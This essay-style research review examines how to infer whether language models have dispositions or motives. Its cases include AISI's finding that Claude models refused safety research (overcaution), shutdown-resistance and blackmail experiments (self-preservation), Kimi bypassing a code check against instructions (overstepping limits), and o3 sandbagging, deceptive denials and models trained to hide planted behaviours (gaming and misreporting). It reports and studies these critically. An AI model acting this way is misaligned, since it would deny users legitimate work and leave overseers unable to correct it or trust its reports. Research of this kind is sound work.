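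In a later OpenAI study, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) found a feature that links two apparently different faults. They examined one model with emergent misalignment and another that validated users' beliefs when it should not have, a form of sycophancy. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad answers, and the same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent.

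The feature is most active on long political arguments, and steering with it makes a model write incendiary text. These results don't establish that it is a common source of partisanship and flattery. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test for a political slant, and incendiary text could count both as malicious and as validation of an angry user. Different causes can also act through the same mechanism, as they may in refusals. The estimates of the feature's contribution are better evidence than steering alone because they concern answers the models actually gave, but they don't show why the feature was active in each case.

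### Outputs, intentions and self-assessments

A single harmful disposition may show in both what a model says about itself and how it treats users. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned versions of each on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect with correct answers or secure code. This gave 15 models, including the originals.

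The researchers gave each model ten tries at each of 320 prompts and scored its most harmful answer to each prompt. They also asked each model what it would do in hypothetical situations and whether it was harmless or harmful. All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Models | Harmful outputs | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
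| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for outputs and zero for intentions. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation was 0.90 between outputs and intentions, 0.89 between intentions and self-assessments, and 0.79 between outputs and self-assessments. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the three measures reflect a shared alignment state.

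The averages suggest this is only part of the explanation. The models retrained on correct trivia produced outputs about as harmful as those of the models trained on insecure code (0.43 against 0.39), but they rated themselves less than half as harmful. If one disposition determined all three scores, models with similar outputs should have had similar self-assessments. The retraining evidently changed how the models described themselves more than how they behaved. A model could also learn to talk like a villain without examining its own behaviour, since villains in fiction often announce their intentions.

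### Dispositions that researchers planted

Claims about an ordinary model's disposition are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a disposition and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, asking auditors to look for one hidden objective behind a model's varied oddities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, which include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties.

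The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaved this way, which was enough to produce the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess to it, using a more effective method for half of them. Combining the 14 behaviours with two methods at each stage gave 56 models.

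The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target model and then made ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful tool had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Steering the target toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

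Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It helped much less with models that learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all if those models also had the stronger training against confession.

Planted cases show how often a method finds a disposition that is there. The auditor missed most of the planted behaviours when it used only conversation, which is good reason to distrust an audit that finds nothing. Planted cases don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report a hidden loyalty, because all 56 models had something to find and the auditor had that information. Suppose an auditor reports a loyalty in 58 per cent of models that have one and in 40 per cent of models that don't (the second figure is invented). A report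 of a loyalty would then multiply the odds that the model has one by only 1.45.

Experiments in which researchers plant a disposition in a model also do not show that ordinary models have dispositions of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one behaviour through one procedure. A commercial chatbot's slants may come from web text, raters and company rules, none of which was designed to produce a single result.

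### Whether models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the broadest claim that ordinary models have something like a value system. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to choose one. The researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, then fitted

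P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the value of an outcome to the model, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x leads y by one unit of combined variation, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable, and they showed fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose between each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, whereas the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The preferences also carried over to some degree from forced choices to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models answered these with the option that had the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time.

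Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 150 American policy proposals and compared the models with simulated politicians. Most of the models clustered together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

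These results are strong evidence that the models' choices aren't random, but coherent choices need not come from a single disposition. A model only needs a stable value for each outcome to be coherent, and the values of 500 outcomes can all be unrelated. Someone who strongly favours gun control and mildly opposes carbon taxes has coherent preferences even if the two views are unrelated. Even a model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would produce few preference cycles.

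The format of the test can also affect the result. In one of the best-known results of Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country, and a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again valued lives unequally on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries.

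Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from the question format. Their other experiments support this. On 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

A neutral answer doesn't prove that the model has no preference. Developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives are equal, and it could learn to say so while still favouring one country in practice. In that case the neutral answer would be evasive and the forced choice more revealing. Alternatively, the forced choice may have turned trivial differences in wording into an apparent ranking. Neither test can show which happened. A better test would use an ordinary task, such as drafting appeals for disaster relief, and check whether the model wrote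 more persuasively for the countries it had ranked higher.

Khan and colleagues tested the ranking of lives, not the policy preferences, so the political result may still hold. But it also depends on forced choices, and some newer models refuse to make some of them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on policy proposals and told the models to answer only "A" or "B". Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused when the two proposals were close in value, so the researchers left it out of the results. A refusal in such cases may reflect indifference or a rule against taking sides, and the method can't distinguish between them.

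### Whether correcting some answers corrects others

Phan and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to directly testing for a shared disposition, because they changed a model and then measured its behaviour on other tasks. They studied unequal treatment that can't be seen in any single answer. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked, but when asked for one on Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a more qualified critique.

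They trained Qwen3 14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked the model to say how good or bad something on the political left or right was, and training rewarded helpful answers. The other half asked it to describe a political topic. For these, the reward was a usefulness score multiplied by a balance score, which was highest for answers midway between a left-slanted and a right-slanted sample answer. The model could not get a high reward by hedging, because a useless answer scored zero however balanced it was.

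| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even tone across paired political subjects | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on those subjects | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Equal help for opposing requests (a separate benchmark) | 82% | 98% |
| Position between simulated Democrats (about −10) and Republicans (about +10) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

The training also made the model value lives more equally in forced choices. Its valuations of other racial groups differed from its valuation of white people by an average factor of about 38 before training and about 3 afterwards. This is the most surprising carry-over in the study, because nothing in the training rewarded valuing lives equally.

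The training and test topics probably overlap, so the results don't establish that correcting some topics corrected others. The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and the test subjects included gun control, affirmative action and abortion. The separate benchmarks mostly show that the changes carried over to new tasks and wordings. To test whether changes carry over between topics, the researchers could train a model only on guns and taxes, then ask it about immigration and abortion. The models that Gaebler and colleagues pushed to the right also shifted on topics left out of the training, so a lean can spread. But a model that learns a general lean in training may not have had one before.

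Other results in the study are evidence against a single disposition to be biased. Phan and colleagues report that rewarding only even tone pushes a model toward hedging, while rewarding only helpfulness leaves the slant in place. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt asking for even-handedness, one kind of answer improved and the other got worse. Its score for even tone rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. The helpfulness score averages how much the model helps each side, so part of the fall may be equal caution toward both.

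### The one-factor test

When an investigator can't retrain a model, she can look for a common cause in the correlations between patterns. Psychologists developed the method in the early twentieth century, after Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If a single factor accounts for the correlations, then the correlation between any two measures i and j is

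rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ,

where λ, the loading, is the correlation between a measure and the factor.

Suppose she measures four patterns in many models: refusal to criticise a government (1), praise of its economy (2), deflection about its prisons (3) and satire of its rivals (4). If their loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlations are as follows.

| | Praise (2) | Deflection (3) | Satire (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
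| Refusal (1) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Praise (2) | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Deflection (3) | – | – | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide the four patterns into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same result each time:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each is λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If refusal and praise also shared a cause that didn't affect the other measures, such as a company rule about that government, their correlation might be 0.70. The first product would then rise to 0.21 while the others stayed at 0.168, and a single factor would no longer fit the correlations.

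The test needs at least four measures. With three, there are as many loadings as correlations, so a single factor can nearly always be made to fit. Vaugrante and colleagues had three, so their high correlations can't show whether one factor is enough. The test also needs many models. With only 15, a true correlation of 0.56 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the products would differ by chance even if a single factor explained all the correlations.

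### Many small causes can look like one

Passing the test would not establish that a single disposition lies behind the answers. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent causes can produce the same pattern of correlations as a single shared cause, if each measure draws on a large random sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 small influences on a model's answers, such as particular sources in its training text or habits of particular raters. They vary independently between models and are equally strong. Pattern i depends on a random share pᵢ of them, and its score is their sum. Two patterns then have about 1,000 × pᵢ × pⱼ influences in common. Dividing by the spread of the two scores gives

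rᵢⱼ = (1,000 × pᵢ × pⱼ) / √(1,000 × pᵢ × 1,000 × pⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

This has the same form as the one-factor equation, with √p in place of λ. If the four patterns depend on 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent of the influences, the correlations on average equal those in the table. The products are again 0.168, even though all the influences are equally important and the model has no disposition to protect the government.

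If a single disposition lies behind all four patterns, removing it should weaken each pattern in proportion to its loading, whereas removing any one of 1,000 small influences should change very little. Wang and colleagues found that single features had large effects, which looks more like a few strong causes than many weak ones. But a feature may combine many small influences from training, so even a successful intervention doesn't rule out many separate origins.

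### Differences between models and causes within one

Correlations between models can also mislead about what happens inside any one of them. Three chatbots might refuse 10, 50 and 90 per cent of questions about elections, and the same percentages of questions about medicine. The two refusal rates would be perfectly correlated across the chatbots, perhaps because more cautious companies install stricter filters for both subjects. But the two filters within each chatbot might be separate, so that switching off one would leave the other unchanged. The correlation would then come from the companies' caution, and no disposition of the model would connect the two kinds of refusal.

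The political positions that Phan and colleagues assign to language models need the same care. They are positions on the axis that best separates 38 simulated American politicians and party platforms, and that axis captures 76.6 per cent of the variation among them. A model's position shows which politicians its choices resemble, but the axis describes how politicians differ. A model can sit at −8 because one disposition shapes all its choices, or because it learned each political view separately from text in which those views usually occur together.

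To test whether one disposition lies behind many answers, an investigator has to change something within one model. She could train it on balanced answers about a single policy, or steer it along one direction, and then measure its answers on policies the change did not target.

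## Deciding whether the model acted from a motive

A disposition that shows up across many topics may still not be a motive. A model can avoid a subject everywhere because it learned to, regardless of what avoiding it achieves. To establish a motive, an investigator needs evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the effects it would have. Such evidence is hard to get, as a dispute about refusals by Claude models shows.

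### Why Claude models declined some safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a model might do so if it had learned to preserve its own capabilities or those of its successors.

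In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, and found no sabotage. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Some of the tasks would have made models less inclined to protect themselves, so self-interest was an obvious explanation for the refusals.

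The design allowed a partial test of that explanation. In some scenarios the research would change the model doing the work, and in others a different model. A model that refused out of concern for its own survival should refuse more often when the research would change it, but the overall refusal rate did not differ. Both models did, however, refuse far more often when the research aimed to change a model's values or its inclination to protect itself than when it aimed to improve, for example, its mathematics.

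This is evidence against simple self-preservation, though Souly and colleagues point out that a model might expect the other model to replace it. The reasons the models gave also suggest different motives. They sometimes said that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances and that models should be able to report wrongdoing. At other times they objected that an AI system should not help to train itself without human oversight, which would be a surprising objection from a model trying to escape control.

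The scenarios may have made the tested models suspicious. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and invented the results of the model's actions. In most scenarios, it had instructions to find misbehaviour and was told that the tested model "must be convinced that the task is against its best interests". It sometimes made harmless tasks questionable, for example by changing a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of tutoring them. When the researchers removed this pressure from the general research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

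Anthropic later investigated similar refusals for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its report on tests of that model. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate alarming behaviour, Anthropic found that the model may have taken the requests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. On this account, the model refused because the user seemed suspicious, not because it had a stake in the research.

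That conclusion is tentative and concerns similar cases rather than AISI's own runs, whose results give it only modest support. Souly and colleagues searched the early Opus 4.5's transcripts for signs that it suspected manipulation. They found that it was occasionally unsure whether it was being manipulated, but rarely certain that it was. If suspicion had caused most of the refusals, we might expect the model to mention it more often, although a model doesn't write down everything that influences it.

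Two refusals during AISI's everyday work are also hard to interpret. In one, Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text that described the test scenarios. In the other, a researcher asked for help editing transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a page of questions and answers justifying the work. The early Opus 4.5 refused even then. The page may have persuaded Sonnet that the request was genuine, or that the research was worthwhile, and these two possibilities would support different explanations.

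The table sets out how three explanations could be separated. The predictions assume that each one acts alone.

| Change in the request | Concern for its own survival | Objection to the aim of the research | Suspicion of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research affects an unrelated model that won't replace it | Fewer refusals | Little change | Little change |
| The request carries convincing proof of the company's approval | Little change | Little change | Fewer refusals |
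| The research would strengthen self-protection in an unrelated model | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Little change |

UK AISI's comparison comes closest to the first row, but it left open whether the other model was a replacement. Tests of later models may not resolve the question either. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview almost never refused safety research, but Anthropic could have achieved this by making the model less suspicious, by changing its view of such research or by training it to accept these tasks.

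### Three views of what counts as a motive

People disagree about whether a language model can have motives, partly because they disagree about what the word means. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physical make-up, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its position would have. He called the last the intentional stance. In his view, any system that we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, whatever it is made of.

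*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts a similar view and defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help to explain a model's behaviour in various contexts. This definition is broad enough to include a habit of agreeing with any statement, which nobody would call a motive. The definition used here adds that a motive must be directed at an outcome. It also needs some limit on how poorly the model may pursue that outcome because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone is compatible with any goal.

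Sceptics doubt that a model is coherent enough for the intentional stance to apply. The same essay credits Jack Lindsey with much of its statement of this objection. A model may be "split-brained", representing one belief at one point in a text and a different one later. One part of the network may drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. The assistant is also a character that the underlying model produces, so its answers may depend on factors that are absent from the character's description of itself.

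*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds two reasons for doubt. Researchers studying animals can start from drives they know exist, such as hunger and fear, but they don't know which drives, if any, to look for in a language model. The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts what they claim to believe, and a chatbot that only converses takes few actions apart from producing text. If it calls two parties equally honest and then writes a much harsher article about one of them, it isn't obvious which text shows what it "really" believes.

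A more practical response is to withhold the word "motive" until a model has shown the same tendency in varied and realistic tests. According to the warning-shot essay, a good test doesn't nudge the model toward the bad behaviour, makes the user's wishes clear and leaves the model a legitimate way to do the task. Many well-known experiments fail one of these conditions. In 86 per cent of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed a person who threatened to delete it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18 per cent. The remaining blackmail still needs explaining, but the 86 per cent figure is a poor measure of what the model would do without the nudge.

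Anthropic (2026), a report on simulations with models from six developers, usefully distinguishes harmful compliance, in which the model carries out a user's harmful request, from cases in which the model pursues motivations of its own. But the researchers were deliberately looking for bad behaviour under controlled conditions, so the cases they found can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

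These views conflict less than they seem to. Dennett's stance offers a meaning for "motive", the sceptics doubt that models have anything that fits it, and the demand for realistic tests concerns how to find out. The sceptics would be right about a particular chatbot if the description "it protects the government" predicted its answers to new requests no better than a list of the words that trigger its refusals. If the description predicted them better, even when protecting the government required unusual behaviour, there would be little reason to deny that the chatbot has a motive.

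### Mistakes and knowing violations

A model with a motive may still not know that it is doing something its user would object to. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore considers separately whether the model knew, using a distinction from Rohin Shah and colleagues. They call a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

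Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides of rent control, and it gives only one side. The chatbot made a mistake if it treated a one-sided set of articles as complete, but it knowingly went against the request if it recognised that the user wanted both sides and left one out. Even a knowing omission need not be partisan, because the chatbot might be following a developer's rule that forbids the missing arguments. A chatbot with a partisan motive could also be making a mistake, if it sincerely treats its favourite arguments as the only reasonable ones.

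The distinction affects what a developer should do. Supplying better articles would correct the first chatbot but would do little to change a chatbot that deliberately leaves out one side, because it could ignore the new articles as it ignored the old ones.

### How model forensics works

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues practised telling such explanations apart in artificial settings where models cheated, deceived or reported wrongdoing. The procedure is now called model forensics. An investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, and lists possible explanations. She then works out what each one predicts and changes the prompt or the setting to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Because there is no known correct answer to check a real model's motives against, *Model Incrimination*,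 which applies the method to six settings, requires several independent experiments to agree.

It is difficult to change only one thing about a setting. An edit may remove a suspected cause only partly, or it may also change something else, as replacing a country's name does. A cause can also remain hidden until a stronger one is removed. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to polish an email to investors for a company in Myanmar. A document showed that the company's technology helped a government agency monitor an ethnic minority. Moving the company to Sweden did not change how often Kimi warned the investors. But after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same move made Kimi's warnings noticeably less frequent.

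### Kimi's shortcut

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out a simpler example step by step, using the older model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add a small file and an automatic check for a type of programming error to a software library, then save the changes. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could fix them all or, against its instructions, bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs.

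The model's written reasoning suggested laziness. It often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes a claim that the model's approach was more proper than the user's. If laziness was the cause, the model should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate of shortcuts did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

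The outsider's question is good evidence against a misunderstanding of the instructions. The falling rate is more ambiguous. Fewer errors also make the task easier, so a model that tended to lose its way in long tasks could produce much the same curve. The remarks about effort favour laziness over this explanation, if they reflect what caused the shortcut. *Model Incrimination* reports a real disposition toward less effortful actions, based on a larger set of experiments.

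The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. Kimi chose the narrow option no more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly.

This is weak evidence of innocence. The model may have recognised the choice as a test, or failed to see that the narrow review would protect it. It may also have been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it, as many people are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which knew it was disobeying would show detectable concealment in 40 per cent of such experiments, and one which did not know would appear to do so in 5 per cent. An investigator who began with even odds would raise the probability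 of knowing disobedience to 0.89 if she found concealment. If she found none, she would lower it only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

She would need to know how often the test detects concealment when it occurs. She could estimate this by running the test on a model that researchers had trained to hide its shortcuts. Without that estimate, it is fair to conclude that Kimi had a motive, in a modest sense of the word, but nobody has shown that it knowingly defied the user.

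### Shutdown and the survival drive

Self-protection is one of the motives people most readily see in a chatbot's evasions, and the most direct experiments on it test how models respond to being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in some cases after being told to allow the shutdown.

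*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. A model that looked around before complying would fail this strict standard.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
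| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. After the advance warning, Gemini's reasoning in every non-compliant run mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, in more than 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the models faced conflicting instructions and that this setting provides little evidence of a survival drive. The replacement result is the strongest support for that conclusion, because a model that wanted to survive would have had the most reason to resist there. But a model that treated the situation as a game would also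 comply, and Gemini's reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

Palisade's later results seem to contradict this. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

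Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setting and found that they worked less well than the team's version. The two groups therefore agree that wording has a large effect, and they disagree mainly about how much to conclude from it. With 100 per cent compliance in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent, and that limit applies only to the wording tested. A 97 per cent interference rate shows that an instruction failed, but not that the model valued its survival. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' own paper attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks.

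A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model may resist shutdown as a means to whatever goal it is pursuing. An explicit instruction can outweigh this reasoning without removing it, just as an employee who obeys an order to stop work may still want to finish. The commenter thought developers couldn't anticipate every such case and write an instruction for it. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrower account, in which the model resists only because shutdown would interrupt its current task. The researcher said a general tendency to preserve itself was possible but not needed to explain the results.

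Both accounts predict that Gemini will comply once the problems are finished, as it did. Their predictions would differ for a model that had no unfinished task but could expect later ones that a shutdown would prevent it from doing. Avoiding shutdown to finish one task is also a weaker basis for attributing a motive of self-protection than a tendency to avoid it across tasks. For chatbots, the corresponding mistake would be to treat a model's refusal to discuss its own replacement as fear, when an instruction about company secrets would produce the same words.

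### Whether o3 meant to do badly

The dispute about OpenAI's o3 concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document stating that any model scoring above 50 per cent will not be released and will have its arithmetic knowledge removed. Some models then get questions wrong on purpose. They may be trying to avoid those consequences, or they may read the document as a hint that the user wants a low score. Singh and colleagues found more support for the second explanation in DeepSeek R1, which often interpreted the document as an instruction.

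The researchers tested this by making the document look less like an instruction, without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they added a note that developers had meant to remove the passage because models shouldn't see it. In another, they lengthened the document, labelled the passage as intended only for developers and removed an opening sentence about whether the model could be deployed. Each version ended the sandbagging in R1 and, without further adjustment, in o3. They wrote that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models.

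A critic who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disputed this in the comments on the researchers' post. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would lead to the loss of its abilities or prevent its release, but not when it would have unrelated consequences. A model that simply mistook a description of consequences for an instruction should have underperformed in both cases. The researchers replied that the prompt began by asking whether the model could be deployed, which made only the deployment consequences confusing. The critic then shared results from prompts without that opening, with 200 runs for each version, and some still showed significant sandbagging. The researchers agreed that these results resolved their objection.

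The critic also argued that researchers can nearly always find some change that makes bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. This is a fair warning, but it applies less to changes the researchers designed for another model before trying them on o3. The researchers withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained the behaviour, but maintained that the setting gives no strong evidence of a wish to avoid the consequences. The critic claimed only that such a wish explains some of the behaviour.

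Both sets of results would make sense if o3 underperformed only when the consequences mattered to its choice and the document also left room to think that a low score was acceptable. Removing either condition would then end the sandbagging, so an investigator who removed only the ambiguity would blame confusion, while one who changed only the consequences would infer a motive. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the consequences and the ambiguity in one experiment, starting from the same version of the document, since the two groups used different versions.

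### How far to trust a model's own account

Written reasoning is the main source of hypotheses in model forensics, and a visible plan to deceive someone is important evidence. But the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that affect its behaviour. Researchers can check this by resampling, where they remove certain sentences from the reasoning, let the model continue differently and see whether it still acts the same way.

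The results vary from case to case. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to tampering with a test. R1 often said no when asked afterwards whether anything suspicious had happened. When the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the identity of the note's author, the rate of deception fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent, so those sentences contributed to the deception, but most of it remained. By contrast, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites evidence that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect in the blackmail experiments with threatened deletion, although a reader of the transcripts would probably have taken them as proof of a motive.

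The email to investors lets us compare the reasons Kimi K2.5 gave with the measured causes of its behaviour. Kimi warned the investors in 65 per cent of runs. The rate dropped to 35 per cent when the researchers replaced the surveillance of people with something ethically harmless. Removing either the legal problems or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 points. Yet when Kimi had to justify its edits as it made them, it mentioned protecting investors in 97 per cent of cases, legal compliance in 96, ethical concerns in 84 and human rights in 72.

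Kimi's answer also depended on how the researchers asked. When asked to rank five possible motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiment. When asked why it had told the investor in particular, it chose protecting the recipient in all 70 cases, but human rights was not among the options. Its disclosures also varied with the recipient. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. A model motivated only by the victims' rights would have had reason to tell the regulator more often. Several considerations evidently acted together, and Kimi did not name them all in any single self-report.

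A model's judgement of its own conduct can also change with its point of view. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking questions that received unreliable answers, but it could cheat by reading the number from a file. After cheating, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases. When it reviewed the same kind of record as an outsider, it never did so. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model had rationalised its behaviour. It could equally have had no settled view and given whatever judgement fit the way it was asked. Either way, asking it only once would have been misleading.

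Training can make self-reports more or less informative. Vaugrante and colleagues found that their models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after retraining, but Sheshadri and colleagues' models had learned not to confess their planted behaviours when asked. A chatbot's denial that it favours a party is therefore almost no evidence if its developer trained it to give that denial. A confession also calls for some caution, because the model may be repeating what people have written about chatbots.

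Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning at all. AISI never saw GPT-5 mention that it might be in a test, but it had no access to GPT-5's full reasoning. It could read the Claude models' reasoning, so comparing them with GPT-5 means little. If future models reason in a form that people can't follow, investigators will lose a way to catch bad intentions and a way to find explanations they hadn't considered. Even with a tool that could answer any yes-or-no question about the reasoning, they would still have to guess which questions to ask, and people don't think first of some true explanations, such as the model suspecting a jailbreak.

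### How much evidence to demand

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying human-like failures of AI, such as deception and self-preservation, often claim more than their evidence supports. The same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a learned habit of finishing tasks or a genuine internal goal. They would still allow words such as "deception", and they ask for less evidence for a claim about what a model does than for a claim about which internal process caused it.

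Their own experiments show how easily measurements can mislead. When they scored the same answers using different AI judges and rules for borderline cases, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers to other questions then counted as misaligned. Studies that attribute misaligned answers to a harmful character should therefore first subtract the share that unusual but harmless training would produce.

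Critics can also demand too much evidence of a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have less sinister explanations, but the cases were chosen to make that point, so the list can't show how often alarm is justified. Some of the explanations still involve something like a motive, including an excessive drive to complete the user's task. The essay also warns that reasonable scepticism will make a real case of misalignment hard to prove, and that a capable model could act only where it had a plausible excuse. If a critic can always answer "the model was confused", that explanation is as hard to refute as the partisan motive that others see in every refusal.
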